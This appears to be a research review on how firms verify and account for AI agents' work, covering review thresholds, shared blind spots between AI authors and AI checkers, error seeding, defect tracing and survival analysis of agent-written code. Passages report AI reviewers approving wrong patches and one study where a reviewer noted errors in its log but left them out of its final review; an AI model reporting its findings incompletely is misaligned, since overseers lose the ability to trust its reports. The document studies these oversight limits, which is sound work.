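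The size of that gap may partly reflect rounding, because systems give their confidence in round numbers and the review threshold can only move in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and met the target by sending every case to a person, which is the same as not using the agent.

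No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review gets 90% of them right, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. At 80%, GPT-5.4 needs review on 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%, while nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a person. The researchers also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy at which each original policy would qualify, which is 80.5% for GPT-5.4's and 67.7% for Sonnet 5's. A hospital could test its own reviewers against these minimums, and should do so on the cases the agent was unsure about, which are likely to be harder for people too.

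Meeting the target also leaves many errors among the accepted answers. Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 answers without review, and the reported reliability implies that about 43 were wrong. The target counts a missed kidney injury and a false alarm equally, although the method allows a separate limit on severe losses.

A firm that can put a price on errors can decide which cases to review without setting a reliability target. It should send a case to a person when the gain in accuracy times the loss from an error is more than the cost of the review. If the agent is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, clinicians are right 90% of the time, and a review costs $50, then review pays when a wrong answer costs more than $500. If clinicians are also right 80% of the time, review never pays at that confidence level, however costly the errors, unless the clinicians' errors differ in severity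 from the agent's.

### Output gets cheaper faster than checking does

Rules like this one assume that there are enough reviewers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that there won't be. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time, and they write it as

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

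Experience makes a checker more efficient. But if wages rise faster than experience does, the best checkers are also the most expensive per task. Work whose faults take years to appear, such as corporate strategy, is the most expensive to verify.

Firms in the model use an agent when it costs less than a worker, and check its output only when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still use agents for these tasks because they keep the savings and bear only part of the harm. The supply of people who can check the work may also shrink, because juniors learn to judge work by doing it, and agents are taking over the work they learn on. Experts who correct agents also produce the data that trains agents to replace them.

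This is a theory, and the paper does not measure either cost curve. Some evidence is consistent with it. Review already takes up most of the expert's time on GDPval at recent success rates. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

Review is a bottleneck only if unreviewed work is worth much less than reviewed work. Suppose the firm in the thousand-output example can still review only 1,000 outputs, but the agent now makes 3,000. With the first agent, each unreviewed output loses $10 on average, so tripling production lowers the total value from $318,000 to $298,000. With the better agent, an unreviewed output is worth almost as much as a reviewed one, so the total roughly triples. Even with the first agent, the firm may not see review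 as a bottleneck if customers bear some of the harm. If they bear a quarter of the $6,000 harm, each unreviewed output earns the firm $140 on average, although the firm and its customers together lose $10.

Catalini and colleagues include in their model an AI checker whose cost falls as computing power grows. They accept that such checking would be cheap, but argue that a checker with the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews will approve that agent's mistakes. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an MIT Sloan article about the paper, Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

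### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

The reply is right about price. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a code review cost about nine cents on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and less than half a cent with the smaller Haiku 5.5. AI reviewers may also check things that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI had read the underlying code, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have done so.

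It is less clear whether AI reviewers catch enough faulty work. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches written by agents for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a manual check of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No combination of model and effort accepted a smaller share than 45%. Across all reviews, the models accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%).

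The stricter tests reject about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark. A reviewer with those two average error rates would reduce the share of accepted patches that are bad to about 11%. That may well be worth a few cents, but it is weak protection. The true catch rate could be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the failing test checks. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes such a review tool.

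A second checker helps only if it catches bad outputs that the first one misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits for how often two models are wrong together. That rate can't exceed the lower of their two error rates, and it can fall below the product of the two only if their errors are negatively correlated. In the first agent's case, the reviewer misses 20 of 100 bad outputs. A second checker that misses 40% of bad outputs would leave 8 if its misses are independent of the reviewer's and all 20 if it misses the same ones, and the fact that both approved an output doesn't show which case applies.

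An outside checker can catch many errors that the author would repeat, and still give the same wrong answer as the author on much of what it misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more so among accurate models and models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) took the questions on which one older model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept repeating the same error, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made those errors on only 9.6% of them. The two figures are compatible because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong, including those that Llama3.1-70B got right.

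Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a different model catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code and documentation with 150 planted errors, all generated by one Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than the Claude model. The study is small and has a single author.

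The harness check shows that a checker can catch some errors made by an agent running the same model. The two used the same model in every run, and the checker still rejected 61% of invalid results. Its task differed from the agent's, since it had to notice when a conversation ended with the job unfinished rather than do the job.

Using a different model also does little when the reviewer lacks information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. On bugs that required knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function, and a panel of models from three families showed a similar spread. In one case all five AI reviews raised a different concern and then declared the code correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so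 the percentages mean little. Catching the billing fault also requires knowledge of the business, because a reviewer who doesn't know which plan should cover the day of the switch has no reason to object to the code.

People share some of these weaknesses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on flawed chains of reasoning, and both found omissions hardest to spot. Models caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. When something is omitted, there is no faulty text for the reviewer to point to. Adding a human reviewer after an AI reviewer therefore won't necessarily catch the omissions the AI missed, and a checklist of what the output must contain might help more.

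### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A firm knows how many bad outputs its reviewers caught, but not how many they missed. It can estimate the number missed by planting known errors, a method called error seeding. Suppose the firm secretly adds 50 bad outputs to the first agent's thousand, and the reviewer catches 40 of them, or 80%. If the reviewer also caught 80 of the agent's own bad outputs, there were probably about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 in total, of which 20 got through.

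Planting fifty errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the estimate of real errors missed ranges from 10 to 39. The firm can also plant outputs it knows are good to measure how often reviewers reject good work. It has to remove everything it planted before the work goes out.

The larger risk is planting errors that are too easy to catch. With the better agent, the reviewer catches 20 of 50 subtle errors. If the planted errors are still the old, obvious kind and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the firm will estimate 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 bad outputs and conclude that five got through, when in fact 30 did. The best errors to plant are therefore the agent's own past mistakes, especially ones that got through review.

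Reviewers also shouldn't be told how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models that were given the number of errors in a text with models that weren't. When GPT-5.4 was given the number, its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but a score for its corrections stayed at 0.20. Evaluators should match each finding to a particular planted error rather than only count findings. Reviewers can also detect an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 research papers from an existing dataset, each with one planted error. The best reviewer caught 27% of the errors, and some of the others appeared in its working log but not in its final review.

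The other method needs no planted errors. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied this method, capture–recapture, to inspections by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. With two reviewers, the Chapman estimate, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, is

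N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects each reviewer finds and m is the number that both find.

Suppose two auditors separately recheck the 830 accepted outputs from the first agent, which contain 20 bad ones. One finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists, so together they have found 16. The estimated total is 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4, which leaves three or four unfound. The first auditor found 6 of the second auditor's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. At that rate, 12 finds imply a total of 20.

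The calculation assumes that the auditors' findings are independent. If they notice the same kinds of error, the estimate comes out too low:

| Defects found by both auditors | Different defects found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (similar blind spots) | 13 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 6 (independent) | 16 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 3 (different specialities) | 19 | 34.8 | 20 |

In the top row, the auditors would conclude that they had found nearly everything when seven bad outputs were still in use. Two copies of one model are likely to produce that result. A person and an AI model may instead produce an estimate that is too high, since *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. False alarms also raise the estimate. If the second auditor in the independent case also reported three sound outputs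 as bad, the estimate would rise from 19.4 to 25, so someone has to confirm each finding before using it in the formula.

A firm could run both pairings and treat the results as rough low and high figures, but they are not strict limits. Neither pairing will count an error that no auditor could recognise. If the rule for the day of a plan change isn't written down anywhere, every auditor the firm hires could miss the double charge, and it might be found only when a customer adds up the days.

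## How software engineers count defects found later

The firm can count the double charge only once a customer reports it. Software engineers call this kind of fault an escaped defect, meaning one found only after acceptance or release. They have several ways of counting escaped defects and the work that follows, but most would record the billing fault late, as very small, or not at all.

### Six measures and the billing fault

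Defect removal efficiency is the share of a product's known defects that the developers removed before release. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) calculates it 90 days after release. If the developers removed 90 defects and customers have reported another 10 by then, the efficiency is 90%. Jones puts the US average at about 85%. Defect removal efficiency is the catch rate from the example of the thousand outputs, with customers' reports in place of planted errors.

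The International Software Benchmark Standards Group stops counting after 30 days, which gives the same software a higher score than a 90-day cut-off does. The billing fault surfaced after about three months, too late for the 30-day score and possibly just too late for the 90-day one. The score also rises when developers make more mistakes that are easy to catch. If two teams each let 10 defects through to customers, the one that removed 900 beforehand scores 99% and the one that removed 90 scores 90%.

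Krishnan points out in *Enhancing Defect Removal Efficiency Using Adoption Rate for Released Products* that the measure ignores how many customers use the product and for how long, so a product that nobody buys can score 100%. Krishnan proposes multiplying the score by the rate at which customers adopt the product, but then a more popular product scores higher even if its quality is no better. Dividing the number of defects customers report by hours of use would probably be simpler. A team also can't calculate the score unless it records when each defect entered the code, and hardly anyone does, according to an old post on Microsoft's site.

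A revert is a commit (a recorded set of changes to the code) that undoes an earlier one. Reverts are easy to count, and one that comes soon after a merge is a fairly strong sign of trouble. But teams also revert sound work, such as when a launch slips, and they fix many faults without reverting anything. After three months other code depends on the billing patch, so the firm would almost certainly correct the faulty line rather than revert the whole patch.

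Churn is the share of lines that developers revert or rewrite soon after writing them. GitClear, a company that analyzes code histories, sets the limit at two weeks, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report in *Will It Survive?* (2026). The billing repair comes far too late to count as churn, and it may change one line out of two hundred. Churn also includes improvements, and Rahman and colleagues stress that a modification does not imply a defect. The result also depends heavily on whether one counts lines or pull requests. In their example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

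Corrective maintenance counts only later changes that repair faults, not improvements. Whoever does the counting must decide which changes are repairs, usually from the commit message. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, count bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. Their program sorts commits by the files they change and the words in the message, and passes unclear cases to a language model. On 100 commits that one of the researchers labeled by hand, the program's agreement with those labels was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

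*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested simple keyword rules and three language models against 618 human labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38 for the keyword rules and 0.69 to 0.72 for the models. Some keyword errors also mainly affect agents. In their earlier paper, Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that credits an agent, which created a false difference between agents and people. Even with perfect labels, corrective maintenance counts repairs, so a team that ignores its bugs looks better than one that fixes them.

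Production incidents are failures of software in use that are serious enough for someone to record. These records come closest to measuring harm, because they usually give the duration, the customers affected and the staff who worked on the problem. But a failure is recorded only if somebody notices it, and the billing server never crashed or slowed down. When the accountant finally writes, the complaint may be filed in the customer-service system as a refund query and never reach the incident log.

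Technical debt is the extra future work that shortcuts in the code create. Programs such as SonarQube, which Xia and Miller ran on weekly snapshots of each project, estimate it from patterns in the code. The billing patch was clear and tidy, so its estimated debt would be close to zero. For clumsy code, the estimate helps forecast upkeep. But a firm that subtracts both the estimated debt at merge and the actual upkeep later counts the same cost twice.

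### Tracing a fix to its cause

All of these measures describe a product or a team. To charge a late defect to the agent, the firm has to know which change caused it. The standard method is SZZ, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). It works backwards from the repair:

1. Search commit messages for bug numbers, and check each match against the bug database, for example by asking whether the database lists that bug as fixed.
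2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted. In the paper's illustration these are lines 20, 40 and 60 of one file.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines. The answers are changes from February 12, May 23 and June 10, 2003.
4. Discard changes that came after someone had reported the bug. The report dates from April 3, so only the February change remains.

A change that fails the fourth step can stay on the list if it was an attempted fix or is a plausible cause of some other bug. In the billing case, if the repair rewrites the line that counts the days and nobody else has changed that line since the merge, the third step identifies the agent's patch.

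Errors start with the first step, identifying which changes fixed bugs. A search for bug numbers in commit messages can mistake the year in "Updated copyrights to 2004" for bug number 2004. In the history of Eclipse, a programming tool, Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of fixed bugs to a change. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) checked the method on 38 Apache projects. Only about half of the commits it labeled as bug fixes were bug fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. One reason for the false labels is that people file requests for improvements as bugs. For every 100 issues correctly labeled as bugs, another 74 were labeled as bugs but were not.

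The third step can identify the wrong commit, because the last change to a line may only have moved a bracket. Later versions of SZZ skip changes to comments and spacing, branch merges, and refactorings, which reorganize code without altering what it does. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) compared versions using fixes in which the developer had named the commit that introduced the bug. The basic method found 69% of these commits, but only 39% of the commits it returned were right. A version that keeps only the most recent candidate found 57%, and 66% of the commits it returned were right.

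Methods that trace edited lines cannot find some causes. Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers have marked fixes with a "Fixes:" line that identifies the faulty commit. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, used 76,046 pairs of fixes and faulty commits to test these methods. More than 17% of the fixes only added lines, so there were no earlier versions of those lines to trace. The billing repair belongs to this group if it only adds one condition for the day of the switch. In over 13% of cases, the fix and the faulty commit had no file in common. In one such case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to update the unit conversion in one of them, so the fix was in a file that the faulty commit hadn't changed.

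AI agents now trace defects to the commits that caused them much more accurately than basic SZZ does. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a project's history and a fix, and let it choose how to search. It mostly read through the list of past commits and then opened the promising ones. On 79 cases, it returned about 61 right commits and 19 wrong ones per run, while basic SZZ returned 52 right and 134 wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the share of causes found with the share of answers that are right, was 0.77, compared with 0.39 for basic SZZ. Each trace cost 17 cents and took 50 seconds.

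Kondo and colleagues then examined the 22 cases in which the agent had disagreed with the developers' labels at least once. The agent was wrong in six and the label was wrong in seven. The other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After the researchers corrected four labels and removed the unclear cases, the agent's F1 rose to 0.94. That score is probably too high, because they rechecked only the labels the agent had disputed.

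In four of the ambiguous cases, an early commit contained a dormant fault, and a later commit triggered it by using the code in a new way. The software worked until the later commit, which would have been harmless without the earlier one. Better tracing can't settle which commit to blame, so a firm needs a rule for such cases before it starts comparing authors, and it should record both commits.

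Tracing errors may affect agents and people unevenly. The basic SZZ method attributes a defect to whoever last changed the line, so it will assign other people's defects to an author who tidies and moves a lot of code. If a firm's agents do most of the tidying, SZZ will make them look worse than they are.

### Changes that are still young

Even perfect tracing covers only the defects that have surfaced so far. A change merged last week has had little time for a defect to surface, so counting it as sound makes the defect rate look too low. Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long things last, accounts for this problem.

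*Will It Survive?* measures how long each line of code lasts, from the merge of its pull request until a later commit changes or deletes it. The observation window ended on December 31, 2025. Lines still unchanged at that point are "right-censored", meaning that they lasted at least until then, but how much longer is unknown. A firm interested in harm would instead measure the time from the merge of a whole change to its first defect.

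Suppose a firm has merged 100 changes, half of them recently:

| | Newer changes | Older changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 50 | 50 |
| Days followed | 30 | 180 |
| Defects in the first 30 days | 2 | 2 |
| Defects from day 31 to day 180 | Not yet known | 6 |

The raw rate is 10 defects in 100 changes, or 10%. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a change gets through each period without a defect, using only the changes still under observation, and multiplies these chances together. All 100 changes were under observation for the first 30 days, and 96 had no defect in that time, which gives 0.96. The 48 newer changes without a defect then drop out of the calculation. Of the 48 older ones, 42 reached day 180 without a defect, which gives 0.875. The chance of lasting 180 days is 0.96 × 0.875 = 0.84, so the estimated defect rate at 180 days is 16%.

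The older changes alone would give the same estimate, 8 out of 50 (16%), because both groups had the same defect rate in the first month. If the newer group had had six early defects, the estimate would be 19.5%, so recent work does add information. Plotting the calculation against time gives a Kaplan–Meier curve, which starts at 100% and drops a step at each defect.

The raw rate can badly mislead a growing firm. If the firm had merged 150 newer changes, with six defects among them, the raw rate would be 7%, but the estimate for 180 days would still be 16%. The rate would seem to have improved only because more of the changes were recent.

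With so few changes, the estimate is rough, and a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 26%. The method also assumes that newer changes will later fail at the same rates as the older ones did. If the firm switched to a different model a month ago, the later part of the curve describes the old model.

To compare two groups, researchers usually fit a Cox model, which estimates a hazard ratio. This is the rate at which one group's surviving changes fail at a given moment, divided by the other group's rate at the same moment. If people's changes follow the curve in the example and an agent's changes have a hazard ratio of 1.5 relative to them, then 1 − 0.84^1.5, or 23%, of the agent's changes will have shown a defect by day 180. The model assumes that the ratio is constant over time. If an agent's defects surface early and people's surface late, the estimated ratio can be near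 1 even though the curves differ considerably.

Lines in one project also tend to change together, so 10,000 lines that one commit rewrites are closer to one observation than to 10,000. In the later of their two papers, Rahman and colleagues ran 22 versions of one comparison across projects. One agent's code changed significantly sooner than people's in 15 versions when they treated lines as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines coming from the same project.

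A change can also disappear for reasons unrelated to defects. Suppose developers rewrite 40 of 100 changes on day 30 to make room for a new feature, before any defect has appeared, and six of the other 60 show a defect by day 180. If the rewritten changes count as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 10%, the rate the firm would have seen if nobody had rewritten anything. But net value depends on the 6% of changes that actually caused a defect. Statisticians call rewriting a competing risk, and they call the share of all changes that have failed in a given way by a given time the cumulative incidence. Xia and Miller used Fine–Gray regression, which compares groups by cumulative incidence, because a later commit can end a line's survival for only one of several reasons.

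### Does a defect cost more the later someone finds it?

Survival analysis estimates how many defects to expect and when. The firm must still estimate what each one costs, and many software engineers would add a large surcharge for defects found late. They usually cite Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Its best-known chart shows the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, and another curve rises about 100-fold for large projects before delivery. The reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code, plus the tests and manuals based on them.

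In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that they are and found little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and the original data points are unavailable. One later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four were fictitious examples. The belief is still widespread. Kemerer and Slaughter, for example, repeat it in a paper on software process improvement.

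The researchers then tested for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged where each defect arose, where they removed it and how long that took.

| Where the defect arose | Median time at an early check | Median time at the last test with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
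| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant. The times for the slowest repairs did not rise steeply either. For requirements defects, 90% of repairs took at most 42 minutes at the first review and at most 126 minutes at system test.

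These results are good evidence against a universal multiplier during development. But all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent early reviews, and the median project lasted about two months. The analysis also doesn't account for severity. Most importantly for late defects, the data stop before delivery, so they include nothing like the billing fault. Menzies and colleagues mention that workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM put the cost of a defect after delivery at 137 and 117 times the early cost on large projects, but nobody can check those ratios because the raw data are missing. It is still unclear whether repairs become much harder after release.

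A firm can avoid the question by pricing the repair and the damage separately:

loss = repair hours × hourly rate + days in use × damage per day

For the billing fault, the repair costs a fixed $2,000 and the invoices add about $44 a day, so the loss after 90 days is about three times the loss on the first day. A misspelled label on an internal page would add almost nothing per day. A fault that deletes records might do all its damage within an hour, in which case the second term should be a lump sum. If old faults do take the firm's developers longer to find, the logged hours will already include the extra time, and a surcharge for age would count it twice.

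### A ledger for accepted work

All this requires records that most firms don't keep. A usable ledger has one entry for each accepted change, and somebody, or a script, opens the entry at merge:

| Item | Entry for the billing patch |
|---|---|
| Who did the work and who accepted it | The agent and its model version, the test suite, the reviewer |
| Benefit against the baseline | Six developer hours, $600 |
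| Costs so far | $10 for the run, $50 for review |
| What the change can affect | Invoices for customers who switch plans, about 600 a month |

The last line is cheap to write on the day, when somebody knows what the code touches, and tedious to reconstruct later.

The firm should recheck every entry at fixed ages, say 30, 90 and 180 days, and whenever someone traces a repair to it. Each check should record whether the change is still in use without a known defect, has caused a defect, or has been removed for some other reason. Those three outcomes are enough to draw the curves. The firm also needs entries for work done by hand, checked at the same ages, as a baseline.

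The best time to record a defect's cause is during the repair, when a developer has just worked out what went wrong. Linux kernel developers do this with a "Fixes:" line, which takes almost no effort to add and which reviewers check along with the patch. According to Lyu and colleagues, developers have written 11,000 to 13,000 of these lines a year since 2019. Where a developer leaves the line out, the firm can have an agent trace the cause and ask a person to confirm the expensive cases. The entry should also give the date the fault first did damage, which may be long before anyone found it.

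A firm can estimate the cost of a repair with the rule used on the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied. It adds up the time each person spent finding the fault, fixing it and checking the fix, excluding interruptions. A half-hour meeting of three people counts as 90 minutes. If one session dealt with several defects, the firm divides the time equally among them, which is crude when one defect took most of the session. The firm then adds the damage outside the development team. Developers on such projects spent less than 3% of their time logging their hours, defects and tasks.

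Repairs can also go wrong, so the firm should check each one at the same ages as the original work and record the results under the original entry. Jones assumes in one worked case that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. Śliwerski and colleagues found that about 24% of fixes in Eclipse led to another fix later, compared with 8% of other changes. The gap was much smaller in the browser project Mozilla (45% against 38%), and both comparisons depend on SZZ.

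The ledger also has to allow for defects that nobody has found yet. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter of *The Economics of Software Quality*, starts from the fact that defect removal essentially never reaches 100%, so every delivery contains latent defects. Accountants handle a likely future cost of uncertain size with a provision, an amount they charge now and correct later. For a change with no known defect, the provision is the probability that a defect will surface later, multiplied by the average loss per defect.

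The chances here come from the survival example. Suppose the average loss from a defect is $1,500, since most defects cost less than the billing fault. A change has a 16% chance of showing a defect within 180 days of the merge, so the firm sets aside a provision of $240. On the day of the merge, the billing patch's net value would then be +$300 instead of +$540. If no defect has appeared by day 30, the chance of one by day 180 is 6 in 48, and the provision falls to $187.50. The firm replaces the provision with the actual loss if a defect appears, or releases what remains if none has appeared by day 180.

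The ten known defects among the 100 changes cost $15,000, and the provisions for the 48 newer changes without a known defect add $9,000. The expected loss is therefore $24,000, or $240 per change, and leaving out the provisions would understate it by more than a third. The baseline, changes written by people, needs a provision too. If 10% of those changes show a defect within 180 days, at the same average loss, the provision for each is $150, and only the remaining $90 of the agent's $240 counts against it.

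Some defects surface after day 180 or never, and the curve contains no information about them. The firm can estimate them by auditing a sample of entries more than 180 days old, using two auditors or planted errors as before. An audit of younger work will also find defects that would have surfaced by day 180, so adding its total to the provision would count those defects twice.

Rare disasters belong on a separate line here too. It is harder to estimate a provision for later defects with a new model, because it has no history. The firm can start with the old model's defect rate and replace it as the new model's entries reach 30, 90 and 180 days. But if the firm changes models every few months, the 180-day figure will always come from a model it no longer uses.

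## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Few firms keep a ledger like this, but researchers can rebuild part of one from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Project histories record every change, and many coding agents sign their work, so researchers can compare what later happens to agents' code and to people's code in the same projects. In two large comparisons, agents' code needed about one and a half times as many repairs as people's code. Others showed no gap, or a gap only for some agents. Nearly all of this research counts repairs and leaves out the damage the code did before it was repaired.

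### Changed about as often, repaired more often

From May 2025 to May 2026, Xia and Miller followed 182 projects that had steady contributions from both agents and people. For each line a commit added, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and why.

Agents' lines of code did not change significantly sooner than people's (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines were changed for corrective maintenance at a 49% higher rate, with a wide confidence interval of 5% to 112%. Bug fixes accounted for most of this difference, changing 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days. The gap opened mostly in the first few weeks after the merge.

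The 4.0% can't be read as a defect rate, because a developer who repairs one faulty line often rewrites sound lines around it, and a repair that only adds a line leaves the old ones unchanged. The ratio of the two groups' percentages is more useful than either percentage alone, as long as repairs rewrite sound lines to the same extent in both groups.

Xia and Miller also looked for traits of projects in which agents' code fares badly. They calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and found that it was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is only limited evidence for review, because the ratio covers all later changes to agents' lines, including improvements, and so doesn't show that unreviewed code needs more repairs. The estimate is also barely significant, and the six traits in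 the analysis together explain 6% of the variation between projects. The researchers suggest that weak testing is also linked to a higher ratio, but their estimate has the opposite sign. Projects that changed more test files had a higher ratio, though not significantly so.

### The same lines analyzed 88 ways

Rahman and colleagues analyzed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. The lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They varied how to follow a line when code moves, what counts as a change, which files to include, and whether the unit counted was a line, a block of lines or a pull request. They compared agents with people both within the same project and across all projects. They also analyzed agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, separately from Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself.

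Whether Devin's code seems to last longer than people's depends on the unit counted. One pull request contains 41.7% of all the lines Devin added, and few of those lines changed later. When each line counts once, the hazard ratio across projects is 0.90, which suggests that Devin's code lasts longer. The ratio rises to 1.19 when each pull request counts once and 1.56 when each block does, which suggests that it is changed sooner. The pull request is probably the best unit for measuring net value, because that is what a reviewer accepts or rejects.

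Most of the apparent differences for Devin could be due to chance. Devin was the agent in the earlier example whose 15 significant results fell to three, and randomly shuffling the labels produced about three as well.

Some findings hold under almost every choice of analysis. Code from supervised agents does not change sooner than people's. It lasts longer in 42 of 44 estimates, significantly so in 24, and only one analysis found that it changes significantly sooner. Copilot accounts for most of this pattern. Within the same projects, none of the 22 analyses found a significant difference between Devin's code and people's, but only 31 projects had code from both, so those analyses could have missed a difference smaller than threefold. People make most of the later changes to agents' code, however the changes are counted.

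The corrective-maintenance result is less stable. Rahman and colleagues re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, labeling the purpose of each change in two ways. Agents' code received less corrective maintenance than people's when the labels were based mainly on keywords, with a hazard ratio of 0.68. The ratio was 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, when language models assigned the labels. Neither result was statistically significant.

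The re-run that used language models to label commits deserves more weight than the one that used keyword rules. The keyword labels matched human labels poorly, mainly because the rules marked too many changes as corrective. They marked 584 commits as corrective that all three language models put in the same other category, while the reverse happened 57 times. The language models' labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other. The result with their labels is in the same direction as the original, but the dataset is too small to confirm it.

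Another part of the same analysis suggests no difference. After correcting for the models' labeling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that repairs make up 24.8% of later changes to supervised agents' code, 26.1% of those to Devin's and 23.1% of those to people's, with wide, overlapping intervals. These shares count commits across all projects, while the re-run counts lines within projects, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other. Together, the two studies make a modest excess of repairs likely, but they don't establish an excess as large as 50%.

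### Counting whole pull requests

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) avoids the problem with line-based measures by checking whether a merged pull request needed a fix within 30 days. The study listed every later pull request that had a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one repaired the specific change. Its judgments agreed with a human annotator's about as well as two annotators' judgments agreed with each other.

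Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had one that was verified in this second step. Relying on shared files alone would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people from the same months. They found that 3.7% of agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week.

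When merged, the agent-written changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the ones that didn't, except that they tended to come from pull requests with more commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix. A firm that can audit only some of its accepted work could start with the pull requests that have the most commits.

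Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged changes for 90 days and counted reverts. Both studies drew on AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, but they rank the agents very differently:

| Who wrote the change | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fixes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
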